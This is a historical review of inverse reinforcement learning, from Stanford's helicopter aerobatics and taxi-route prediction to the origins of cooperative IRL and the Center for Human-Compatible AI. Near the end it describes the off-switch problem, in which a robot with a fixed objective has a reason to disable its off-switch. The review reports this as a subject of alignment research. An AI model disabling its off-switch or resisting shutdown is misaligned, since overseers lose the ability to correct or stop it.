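The difficulty arises because the algorithm chooses each set of weights to separate the expert from the machine's earlier attempts, without requiring the resulting policy to fly well. A bad intermediate policy does no damage in a driving simulator, but it could crash a real helicopter. Even the final lottery among policies is only good on average, so it could still cause an occasional crash.

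The researchers spent about an hour setting the weights for the flip by hand, until the simulated helicopter could flip indefinitely. The real helicopter oscillated, which it hadn't done in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty on rapid changes in the controls, which produced the final controller. They used the same weights for the rolls.

The funnels were the best of these manoeuvres. In one flight the helicopter flew twelve circles with a five-metre radius and a typical position error of 1.5 metres. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert human pilots can maintain that accuracy for one or two circles at most. The flips and rolls were reliable, but the group later judged them to be only at the level of a novice.

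### The flight the pilot meant to make

The main obstacle to harder maneuvers was having to write the target trajectory by hand. In the tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings quickly back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Its angle, movement and thrust depend on each other in such complicated ways that the group repeatedly failed to write a trajectory that worked. A pilot could demonstrate the maneuver, but not perfectly. During a flip, for example, the helicopter drifts away from where it started, and a controller that used one demonstration as its target would copy the drift.

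Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, started from the observation that a pilot makes different mistakes each time. Several imperfect demonstrations may therefore contain enough information to work out the flight that the pilot intended. Simple averaging won't do, because the pilot flies faster on some attempts than on others and because the average of several possible flights may itself be impossible. They treated the intended flight as a hidden sequence of states and controls, z, and each demonstration, y, as a distorted recording of it:

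z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + d(j) + noise

In the first equation, f is a crude model of the helicopter and b(t) is a slowly changing correction to it, so the intended flight has to be physically possible. In the second, τ(j) is the moment in the intended flight that corresponds to moment j in the demonstration, and d(j) is the pilot's gradual drift.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the timing fixed and estimates the intended flight and the amount of noise, using a standard method for recovering a hidden path from noisy measurements. It then holds the intended flight fixed and stretches or compresses the timing of each demonstration to match it, using a technique from speech recognition, where people also say the same thing at different speeds. The researchers could also enter advice as additional noisy measurements, and did so with the pilot's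 knowledge that a flip should stay in one place and the rule that a loop should lie in a vertical plane.

Lining up the demonstrations also improved the dynamics model. The rotor stirs up air that affects the helicopter but is hard to measure, and in violent manoeuvres the crude model's predictions of vertical acceleration could be wrong by as much as 3g. These errors recurred at the same points in each demonstration, so Coates and colleagues fitted a separate model for each moment of the manoeuvre, giving most weight to data from within a second or two of it.

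With the new target and models, the helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt. In the rolls, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the 2006 controller. It also flew an airshow of eleven items in rapid succession, including loops, a fast backward funnel and upside-down hovering. Its typical position error was 3.29 metres in the first airshow and 1.75 metres after the researchers added data from its own flights to the model.

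Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) described the complete procedure in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*. They needed 20 minutes of general flight data, which they reused for every manoeuvre, and about ten demonstrations of each new manoeuvre, typically keeping the best five. Teaching the helicopter a new manoeuvre took less than an hour. In flight, the controller recalculated its plan 20 times a second, looking two seconds ahead. Without this recalculation, the helicopter could still complete an airshow on a calm day, though less accurately, but some manoeuvres were impossible in strong wind.

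They also described two feats that relied less on copying. In an autorotation, a pilot whose engine has failed lands the helicopter using energy stored in the spinning rotor. The researchers set the glide speeds to typical values from their pilot's flights. They took the final slowing-down from the best demonstration and slowed it further so that it ended with no forward speed. All 25 landings were gentle and caused no damage. In "chaos", often considered the hardest manoeuvre, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis. Nobody had demonstrated it, so the researchers separated the spin from the rest of the motion, took the flips from demonstrations of ordinary flips, and set the spin at 320 degrees per second.

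The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. That fits the recorded flights, in which the computer usually stayed closer to the target than he did. But the target was an estimate of what he had intended to fly, so closeness to it is a better measure of consistency than of style.

### How much of it was inverse reinforcement learning

Very little of what flew came out of an IRL algorithm. The two generations of controller were built from these parts:

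| Part | Flips and rolls, 2006 | Airshows, 2007 and 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | One model from the pilot's flights | A model for each moment, from aligned demonstrations |
| Target trajectory | Hand-written | An estimate from several demonstrations |
| Reward weights | Hand-set, after IRL gave unsafe values | Hand-set; a wide range worked |
| Controller | DDP | DDP with constant replanning |

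The reward weights mattered in 2006 because a helicopter can't flip while staying perfectly still, as the target required. Some error was certain, and the weights determined which errors to accept. The later targets were flights that the helicopter could very nearly perform, so there was much less to trade off. Abbeel and colleagues give this as the likely reason many different reward functions worked in those flights. Better target trajectories had made it less important to infer the right reward function, which was the purpose of IRL.

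Dividing the credit between the trajectories and the dynamics model is harder. The improvement in the rolls can't be credited to either one alone, because the later controller had a new target trajectory, new models and constant replanning. The tic-toc suggests that the trajectory mattered, since the researchers blamed their earlier failures on the difficulty of writing one. In the airshow, they kept the same target trajectory and added flight data to the model, so the fall in error from 3.29 to 1.75 metres is due to the model.

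Accounts of the project tend to blur these distinctions. The news report *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008) describes machines that learn stunts by watching other helicopters perform them. That is a fair description of how the trajectories were learned, but the weights were set by hand. Ge's slides on Abbeel and Ng are more misleading, because they place the helicopter under apprenticeship learning through a reward function, with a diagram in which the teacher's flight feeds into a box marked "Learn R". The abstract of Ng's talk *Reinforcement Learning, Apprenticeship Learning and Robotic Control* (2009) is more balanced. It lists the need to learn the reward as one of three difficulties in controlling robots, alongside safe exploration and inaccurate models.

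The diagram is still defensible in a broad sense, because the helicopter did get its goal from the pilot. In the later flights the reward was a penalty for straying from the target trajectory, so whoever supplied the target supplied most of the reward. Abbeel and colleagues even headed their account of the trajectory algorithm "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations". But the algorithm did not guess at weights, consider rival policies or match feature expectations, and Coates and colleagues made the distinction when they described IRL as work that "extracts a reward function (rather than a trajectory)". A target trajectory also transfers less well than a reward over general features, because it specifies how to fly one particular loop but not what to do if there is a tree in the way.

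The 2004 algorithm had clearer successes on the ground. According to Ge's slides on Abbeel and Ng, a car learned how to weigh smoothness, tight turns and distance from obstacles in one car park, then used those weights to navigate another. It could learn a neat style, a sloppy one or one that reversed freely. A four-legged robot learned to trade off 25 features of its footing from one simple board, with about 20 labelled footsteps, and then crossed terrain it had not seen. Its teachers gave it advice at two levels, the path of the body and the placement of the feet. In both cases the learned reward transferred to new surroundings, which the 2004 theorem doesn't guarantee.

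The people who taught these robots also did more than perform the task. The helicopter's pilot swept the controls purely to show how the aircraft responded, repeated each manoeuvre about ten times, and explained what a good flip should look like. The algorithms nevertheless treated his demonstrations as an expert's attempts to fly well, not as examples he had chosen to help a learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2016, when they made apprenticeship learning a special case of a game in which the human can choose what to show.

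## 2006 to 2015: uncertain rewards, deliberate teaching and robot assistants

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm produced lists of policies and guessed reward weights, but gave no reason to prefer one guess over another. This mattered little while the machine stayed in the setting where the expert had performed. But a robot that crosses new ground every day needs weights that work on unfamiliar maps, and a robot that helps a person needs a measure of its uncertainty about what the person wants.

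### Learning costs for a planner

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) dealt with outdoor robots that plan long routes. Such a robot has a perception system that detects features of the ground, such as slope and vegetation, and a planner that finds the lowest-cost path across a map. Engineers usually tuned the conversion from features to costs by hand. Ratliff and colleagues developed a method to learn it from example paths, which could come from several maps with different starts and goals.

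They looked for weights w under which the teacher's path y* beats every other path y by a margin that depends on how different y is:

w·f(y*) ≥ w·f(y) + L(y)

Here f(y) is the list of feature totals along path y, and L(y) can count the places on y that the teacher did not visit. A path close to the teacher's may score almost as well, but a very different path must score much worse. Often no weights satisfy every inequality, so the method allows violations but penalizes them.

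To learn the weights, the computer adds a bonus to places off the teacher's path and runs the planner. If the planner returns a different path, the computer shifts the weights towards the teacher's feature totals and away from the planner's. Each round runs the planner only once per example, so the method can use A*, a standard fast route-finding algorithm.

One test used a satellite image. One example path along a road taught the planner to keep to roads in another part of the image, and one through woodland taught it to stay hidden among the trees. A second test used laser measurements from a helicopter and included two alternative methods. The first, a classifier that predicted the next step from local features, was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly. The second learned from areas that a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost, which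 is more explicit information than a path provides. Its cost map looked right, but the planner still chose worse routes with it.

Ratliff and colleagues' method needs a reward that makes the planner imitate the teacher, whether or not the teacher has such a reward in mind. They did not claim to have discovered what the teacher wanted. The method also returns a single set of weights, without showing which are well supported and which are arbitrary.

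### A probability for every reward

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept every reward function in play and gave each one a probability. They started with a prior over rewards and updated it by Bayes' rule as they saw the expert act. For this they had to say how likely an expert with a given reward is to take each action, and they did not want to assume that experts never err. They used

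P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Z

where Q*(s, a) is the value, under reward R, of taking action a once and acting as well as possible afterwards, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities in state s add up to 1. An agent of this kind is noisily rational: it makes cheap mistakes fairly often and expensive ones rarely. The number α expresses how reliable the expert is. At zero the expert acts at random, and as α grows the expert comes closer to perfection.

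In the lorry example, the driver behind is equally likely to be nervous or calm. For a nervous driver, following is worth 10 and overtaking 8. For a calm one, overtaking is worth 18, and following for one more step before overtaking is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. Under the formula with α = 1, the probability of staying behind is 88 per cent for a nervous driver and 31 per cent for a calm one. If the driver stays behind, the probability of nervousness rises from 50 to 74 per cent. With α = 2, a nervous driver stays behind 98 per cent of the time and a calm one 17 per cent, so the probability of nervousness rises to 85 per cent.

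Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine that has to settle on one policy under such a belief should average the rewards and plan for the average. This works because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later extended the result to the robot in their game. If the machine now takes over the driving, following for ever is worth 10 to either kind of driver. Overtaking is worth 8 to a nervous driver and 18 to a calm one, which averages 10.6 with α = 1 and 9.5 with α = 2. On the same evidence, the machine therefore overtakes with α = 1 and follows with α = 2, so its choice depends on α, the engineer's guess about how reliably people act.

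The prior also makes explicit an assumption that Ng and Russell had built into their 2000 algorithm. If the observer knows the whole policy and the policy is optimal, that algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior concentrated near zero. Their penalty on complicated rewards is therefore equivalent to assuming that most states hardly matter to the agent.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. The demonstrators were deliberately imperfect programs, one that had stopped learning a little short of the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The estimated rewards were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. No people took part in the tests. The method also requires heavy computation, because it takes a random walk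 through the space of reward functions and has to solve the MDP again whenever the best policy changes. Fifteen years later, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still knew of demonstrations of the method only in relatively simple environments, such as small MDPs.

### Taxi drivers and the maximum-entropy model

Maximum margin planning struggles when no reward makes the demonstrated path both optimal and clearly better than its rivals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this happens often, because people err and features leave things out. They went back to Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's feature totals. Many patterns of behaviour have the same totals, as in the lane-changing example. Ziebart and colleagues chose the pattern with the greatest entropy,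 which is the most random one that still matches the totals, so that it expresses no preference beyond what the data require. When every move succeeds, this leads to a simple formula:

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

The reward is a weighted sum of the path's features, and Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths. Suppose three routes to the station have rewards of −1, −2 and −3. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.553, so the driver takes the best route 67 per cent of the time, the next 24 per cent and the worst 9 per cent. Doubling every reward would not change the best policy in an ordinary MDP, but here it raises the best route's share to 87 per cent. The size of the rewards therefore reflects how consistently a person chooses as well as what they prefer.

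The learning rule compares each feature's total in real driving with the total the model predicts. If real drivers cover more motorway miles than predicted, the computer raises the weight on motorways, and it adjusts every feature's weight this way until the totals match. When outcomes don't depend on chance, this search cannot get stuck at a second-best answer. Once the totals match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to a single random policy instead of a random choice among several policies.

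Ramachandran and Amir's formula applies the noise to each action, whereas this one applies it to the whole path, so the two can give different probabilities. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch of road, the action-by-action formula splits the probability evenly at the first junction and again at the second. The separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order and the percentages change. The path formula gives each route a third in both directions.

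Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on people. They collected satellite positioning data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The model described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and then predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination:

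| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90 per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noise in each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gains are statistically significant but modest. The model's greater advantage over maximum margin planning is that it gives probabilities, which can be used with Bayes' rule to predict where a driver is going. The probability of each destination is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a driver heading there would have taken the route so far. Driving west is a very inefficient way to reach a destination in the east, so eastern destinations become unlikely early in a westbound taxi's trip.

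The formula is only approximate when actions have random outcomes. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the entropy of whole paths then favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, because the world's randomness counts towards the total entropy. Ziebart later introduced maximum causal entropy, a version that counts only the randomness in the person's own choices. By 2022 it was the most popular form of IRL.

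All of these models treat departures from the best behaviour as mistakes. A taxi driver might take the worst of the three routes to show a trainee where the hospital is. An observer using the formula would expect that route 9 per cent of the time, and would shift the weights slightly in favour of that route's features. The model cannot represent a driver who chose the route because somebody was watching.

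### A game against the worst case

In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the upper limit in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee by planning for the worst possible reward. They imagined a game in which an apprentice chooses a policy ψ, which may be a lottery, and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the expert:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

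The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent gains whatever the apprentice loses. Since the apprentice can always do at least as well as the expert, v* is never negative and can be positive. Suppose the expert's totals for two features are 4 and 6, and the apprentice can reach 7 and 8. The opponent does the most damage by putting all the weight on the second feature, where the apprentice leads by 2, so the apprentice beats the expert by at least that much whatever the true weights are.

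The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then increases the relative weight of the features on which that policy does badly compared with the expert, and repeats. The number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, rather than with k ln k as in Abbeel and Ng's method. In a follow-up, *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) solved the game as one linear program, which was up to a hundred times faster in their experiments. They also showed how to convert any lottery into a single policy with the same average reward.

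Because the weights cannot be negative, the engineer has to know whether more of each feature is good or bad. Syed and Schapire showed the effect of this knowledge in a driving simulator like Abbeel and Ng's. One "bad" expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced these figures exactly, while the new algorithm drove at medium speed and never crashed or left the road. The new algorithm achieved the same results with no expert at all, so the improvement in this test came from the engineer's labels. Such labels help when the expert is incompetent, but they would also make the machine avoid collisions when the expert really wanted to hit other cars, like the "nasty" driver of 2004. An engineer who is unsure about a feature can include both it and its negative. If every feature is doubled like this, v* falls to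 zero and the machine goes back to imitating the expert.

The human expert isn't a player in this game. The demonstrations end before play begins and enter the game only as the fixed totals μ_E. The opponent represents the engineer's ignorance of the reward, and neither player's objective includes teaching.

### Asking questions and choosing what to show

A learner with a belief about the reward can calculate the value of asking a question. With α = 2, the machine behind the lorry thinks the driver is 85 per cent likely to be nervous, so it follows, for a value of 10. Suppose it can instead ask the driver and follow for one step while it waits for the answer. It will then keep following if the driver is nervous and overtake if the driver is calm, for an average value of 11.2. Asking therefore has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 11.2, or about 11.1, which is more than the 10 from following without asking.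 Planning for the average reward leaves out this gain because it doesn't account for anything the machine might learn later.

DAgger had already used the learner's behaviour to determine what to ask the expert, but it collected correct actions and never inferred a reward. Another option is to ask people which of two behaviours they prefer. Gleave and Toyer note that such comparisons can avoid the ambiguity of demonstrations but require more mental effort from the user.

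A good teacher can reduce how many of these questions the learner needs to ask. Algorithmic teaching is the study of how to pick the most informative examples for a learner. It had dealt only with classification until 2012, when Cakmak and Lopes applied it to sequential decisions in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*. The teacher chooses starting states, an expert performs optimally from each one, and the learner runs IRL on these demonstrations. Their algorithm picks the starting states that leave the learner least uncertain about the reward.

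The world with states A and B shows why the starting state matters. The rewards at A and B can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the expert moves from A to B and stays there, half of the possible pairs of rewards remain, and repeating the demonstration rules out no more. If the teacher instead starts the expert at B with the door to C open, and the expert stays at B, only three-eighths of the possible pairs remain, because the expert has chosen B over both A and C, where the reward is 0.

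Cakmak and Lopes tried the algorithm on navigation tasks and ran a user study. Their teacher must choose all the demonstrations in advance, without seeing what the learner gets wrong, and once a demonstration starts, the expert does whatever is best for the task. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, treated the teacher as a decision-maker who can switch policies to teach different parts of an environment. Their learner had to learn a model of the environment rather than the teacher's reward.

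In 2013 Anca Dragan, later one of the designers of the cooperative game, and Siddhartha Srinivasa studied the reverse problem, in which the robot knows its goal and the person watching has to infer it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the task as finding the motion that best communicates an agent's intention, which requires a model of how the observer draws conclusions.

The maximum-entropy formula can supply such a model. Suppose a robot's hand is 5.10 units from each of two cups that stand 2 units apart. Distance is the only cost, and the observer considers only the shortest way to finish each reach. If the hand moves 2 units straight towards the left cup, it is then 3.10 units from that cup and 3.34 from the other, and the observer assigns a probability of 56 per cent to the left cup being the goal. If the hand instead swings out to the left for 2.5 units, it is then 3.04 units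 from the left cup and 3.91 from the right, and the probability is 70 per cent. The detour makes the whole reach 0.44 units longer, but it makes the observer surer of the goal early on. A person demonstrating for a robot could also take a longer path to make the goal clearer, but the IRL models above assume that the demonstrator never does.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A personal assistant has to be useful while the person is still working. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gave a general model of this kind of help. Fern and colleagues had presented a first version in 2007 as an "assistant POMDP", and *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) introduced the name "hidden-goal MDP".

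At the start of each episode, a user picks a goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The user and assistant then take turns acting. The assistant sees the state of the world and the user's actions but not the goal, and it may do nothing on its turn. Both work for the same reward, measured from the user's point of view, which avoids the problem in Russell's coffee example. Fern and colleagues make a similar point with a secretary, who learns about the boss in order to help and doesn't normally replace the boss.

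The assistant's problem is a POMDP in which only the user's goal is hidden. After each user action, the assistant updates its belief about the goal using Bayes' rule and a model of the user's policy. Fern and colleagues started with the noisily rational formula for this model and adjusted it as they learned the user's habits.

Finding the best way to help is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a certain outcome, so it is widely believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. Fern and colleagues therefore had their assistant use a shortcut. It averages each action's value over all the goals, weighted by how likely it believes each goal to be, as though it were about to learn which goal is right. This gives no credit to actions that only gather information, such as asking questions. The researchers argued that the loss is often small because people pursuing a goal tend to reveal it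 quickly.

They proved a stronger result for a simpler case. In this case, the assistant offers one piece of help at each step, the user accepts any offer that suits the goal, and a wrong offer carries no penalty. The assistant offers the help that suits the largest share of the goals still possible. Every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability, so with eight equally likely goals the assistant can be wrong at most three times.

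Twelve graduate students tried the assistant in two computer games. In one, they moved around a grid of 49 squares with doors between them, and the assistant tried to open the right door in advance. The better of two versions saved 55 per cent of the user's actions, compared with 25 per cent for opening doors at random and 78 per cent for an assistant that knew the goal. In a cooking game, the better version saved 64 per cent. Fern and colleagues also used a simulated user to replay 810 requests to open or save files. With their assistant, the user needed an average of 1.23 clicks to reach the right folder, compared with 1.37 for an existing prediction tool and 2.6 for the Windows default.

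In the model, the user is part of the environment. Fern and colleagues describe their user as "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant" and suggest relaxing this assumption in later work. In the door game, some students kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. A user who understood how the assistant learns might begin with an inefficient step that reveals the goal at once. The assistant could learn to recognize such a habit from experience, but nothing in the model would lead the user to adopt it.

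Shared-control robots apply the same idea to a machine that a person is already steering. An operator might guide a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object the operator wants and helps reach it. The robot can use the taxi model's method of guessing destinations, and averaging over possible goals lets it help before it is certain. If two cups stand at the far side of a table, moving the arm forward helps with either. But the operator also responds to the robot's movements, and may push hard to the left because the arm has started drifting towards the cup on the right. A robot that models the operator as working alone will treat that push as ordinary steering and may overestimate how far left the target is.

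The table below compares the models. The human counts as a planner only if the model lets them choose actions or demonstrations for the effect on the learner. No model in the table has an unqualified "yes" in every column, but the cooperative game of 2016 would.

| Model | Does the learner act? | Does the human know of the learner? | Is the reward shared? | Is the human a planner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
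| Maximum margin planning | After training | No | Fitted, then adopted | No |
| Bayesian IRL | After training | No | Inferred, then adopted | No |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Only predicts, in the taxi test | No | Inferred | No |
| Syed and Schapire's game | After training | No | Worst case assumed | No |
| Cakmak and Lopes | No | Yes | No, the teacher's aim is learning | Yes, in choosing where to start |
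| Walsh and Goschin | No | Yes | No, the teacher's aim is learning | Yes, in choosing policies |
| Dragan and Srinivasa | Roles reversed: the robot acts and the human infers | Yes | No | No, the robot is |
| Hidden-goal MDP | Yes, at once | No | Yes | No |
| Shared control, operator modelled as alone | Yes, at once | Only in practice | Yes | No |

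## 2014 to 2016: how inverse reinforcement learning entered alignment research

Researchers built these models to help robots plan better routes or to save office workers a few clicks. By January 2015 Russell was recommending IRL as a way to make sure that machines more capable than people would still act for human ends. Over the next twenty months he named the cooperative version, won a grant to develop it, wrote the paper with three colleagues and secured funding for a research centre.

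### A remedy for an old worry

Some twenty years before this use of IRL, Russell was already worried about what would happen if AI succeeded. In an April 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he recalls that the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" because people in AI didn't seem to be thinking about that question. In August 2013 he chaired a panel on the question at IJCAI, one of the field's main conferences. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, remembers the discussion as intense but cordial.

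In December 2014, Stuart Russell was urging researchers to rethink the goals of their work, according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute quotes the core of his argument, that the utility function people specify for a machine (roughly, its reward function) may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down.

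Russell included IRL as a remedy in his slides for a talk on 3 January 2015. He gave it in Puerto Rico, at a conference of AI researchers, economists and lawyers held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The programme, in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists his talk on the first morning. His slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, list IRL under the heading "Value alignment". Below it is "Cooperative IRL", defined as learning "a multiagent reward function whose Nash equilibria optimize the payoff for humans". A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others.

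Russell had the name and the idea of a game before he had the final definition. On a natural reading of the slide, the designer may give the robot a reward that differs from the human's, whereas in the 2016 game the two rewards are identical. The two friends deciding where to meet have one equilibrium at the station and a worse one at the café. If one friend is a robot whose designer rewards it for going to the station whatever the human does, the café is no longer an equilibrium and the pair meet at the station. In the 2016 game the pair can still end up at the café, a difficulty that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to later work.

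He gave a fuller account the same month on Edge, a website that had asked public intellectuals for their views on machines that think. (MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* dates the essays to January. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI.) His essay already used the coffee example, and in it he wrote that the robot learns to play its part in a decision involving several agents, without coming to want coffee itself.

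Russell also suggested giving the machine a very broad prior over what people might value and making it risk-averse. Before doing anything serious, such a machine would talk to people at length and read their literature and history to learn what they want. He didn't expect this to be easy in practice, since people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed.

That January, Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", which eventually gathered more than 8,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published the research agenda behind it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which gives IRL one sentence. They write that IRL "may offer a viable approach" for systems that must acquire values while they run, and cite the 1998 and 2000 papers but none of the robotics work that followed. They also mention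 alternatives, such as methods modelled on how people acquire ethical values.

Quanta's reporter met Russell in March at a physics conference in Texas. When she asked how to align a machine with human values, he called IRL "one answer" and gave the coffee example again. He said books, films and the web would supply further evidence about what people do and what they think of it. Quanta condensed the conversation, and the published interview doesn't include the cooperative version, so readers would have come away with the 1998 idea applied to human values.

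### The grant of July 2015

Elon Musk was among the speakers in Puerto Rico. On 15 January CSER (2015) announced that he had given $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI, and that the Future of Life Institute would distribute the money. Russell had presented cooperative IRL twelve days earlier, and the programme later funded it.

Nearly 300 teams applied for the grants. On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) named 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over three years. Most projects were to start by September. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) mentions three projects on learning people's preferences by observing them, including work at Berkeley and Oxford.

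Russell's award was $342,727. In the abstract, as printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, he describes the core of his approach as "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". It would allow for the fact that people and machines can take different actions. He set himself four aims:

1. Create a mathematical framework for questions about value alignment.
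2. Develop and test ways to align a machine's values with those of people.
3. Work out how a person's potential loss depends on how well aligned the machine is and how good it is at making decisions.
4. Understand what the limited computing power of people and machines means for alignment.

The last aim addresses a weakness in IRL. Russell's summary of the project gives the example of a machine that assumes human behaviour is close to optimal. Because nobody has cured cancer, the machine might conclude that nobody much wants a cure. The 2016 paper mostly serves the first aim, since its theory assumes that the human can play the game optimally.

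The abstract alone is weak evidence that the idea came before the paper. The grant page is dated 2023, and the September 2016 profile that reprints the abstract, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016), appeared when the paper already existed. But in the abstract Russell writes about the work in the future tense, as in a proposal, and the January slides use the same name for the approach.

Russell sat on the committee that organised the conference, drafted the letter, co-wrote the research agenda that named IRL, and then won a grant to extend IRL. Reviewers chose his proposal from nearly 300, and other groups also won grants for work on learning preferences from behaviour. But because Russell was involved in the letter, the agenda and the grant, they can't count as three independent signs that AI researchers had settled on IRL as the way to align machines.

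### Four people and their earlier work

In a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, the paper's first author says he was working on hierarchical robotics when, towards the end of his first year as a doctoral student, his adviser came back from a sabbatical and began talking about value alignment and existential risk. About a year later, Hadfield-Menell made this his main subject.

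Hadfield-Menell gave the interview in April 2018, in his fifth year, which puts the adviser's return around the middle of 2014 and the change of subject around the middle of 2015. He had three advisers and didn't say which one he meant, but it was almost certainly Russell, who held a visiting chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014. If these dates are right, Russell's slide came before Hadfield-Menell committed to the subject. Russell may not have had the idea alone, though, because the two could have been discussing it for months.

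Hadfield-Menell explains their aim in theoretical terms. An MDP takes its reward function as given, and he thinks this was a reasonable way to make progress but kept the field from noticing how much depends on getting the reward right. His work in robotics had shown him where the reward comes from in practice. In a later interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, he recalls that when he worked on motion planning, he had to make sure himself that the simulations and robots did what he wanted. In a laboratory, an engineer can break some hardware and try again. Hadfield-Menell doubted that this informal checking would be enough once machines left the laboratory.

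The other two authors, Abbeel and Dragan, had also spent years on robots. Abbeel brought experience with apprenticeship learning, and his helicopter work had shown him how much a teacher does besides demonstrate. Dragan studied how people and robots understand each other. In her work with Srinivasa, the robot chose movements that would reveal its goal, and the human in the 2016 game had to do the same for the robot. Russell had posed the original problem, but he came to it from the theory of rational decision-making. The worry about advanced AI therefore seems to have entered the collaboration through Russell, who had the least background in robotics.

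The paper may not show all of that worry. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the limits on how well people can communicate their goals to a machine were probably part of the motivation for the paper, but not something "you could get through peer review in 2015". He also recalls that few AI researchers then knew much about AI safety. The paper does open with Wiener's warning and cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the long-term stakes, but it is still an imperfect record of why its authors wrote it.

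### Robotics workshop, course and colloquium

On 18 November 2015, Russell gave a talk called "Value Alignment" at a workshop on algorithms for human–robot interaction. Kumar's profile lists 19 of Russell's talks and panels between November 2015 and June 2016, and this is the only one at a robotics meeting. Most of the others were for general audiences or policymakers, with titles such as "Killer Robots, the End of Humanity, and All That". In spring 2016 he taught a graduate course at Berkeley on "Human-Compatible AI" to about 20 doctoral students from several disciplines and five undergraduates. The course led to a weekly research meeting.

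Alignment researchers examined the game closely at a colloquium series that MIRI co-hosted from 27 May to 17 June 2016. In his slides, Russell presented IRL, the two-player game and the off-switch problem. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. If the robot is instead unsure of the human's objective, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the human will presumably use it only when that leads to something better. Hadfield-Menell gave a talk on the same problem and showed in a small example that the robot can still have this reason when the human makes some mistakes.

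The participants liked the proposal and looked for cases where it would fail. In one, a person wants to solve a difficult puzzle but gives up because they need a hint from the machine. A machine that assumes the person is playing the game perfectly will infer that they never cared about the puzzle, so it will never offer a hint if doing so carries any penalty. The cancer example in Russell's grant proposal shows the same problem on a larger scale, and the new game had inherited it from IRL.

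### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

On 29 August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its founding grant, $5,555,550 over five years. This was about sixteen times what the Future of Life Institute had awarded Russell. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that treats advanced AI as a possible source of global catastrophe. Russell was to lead the Center, with these investigators and collaborators:

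- Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley
- Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell
- Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan

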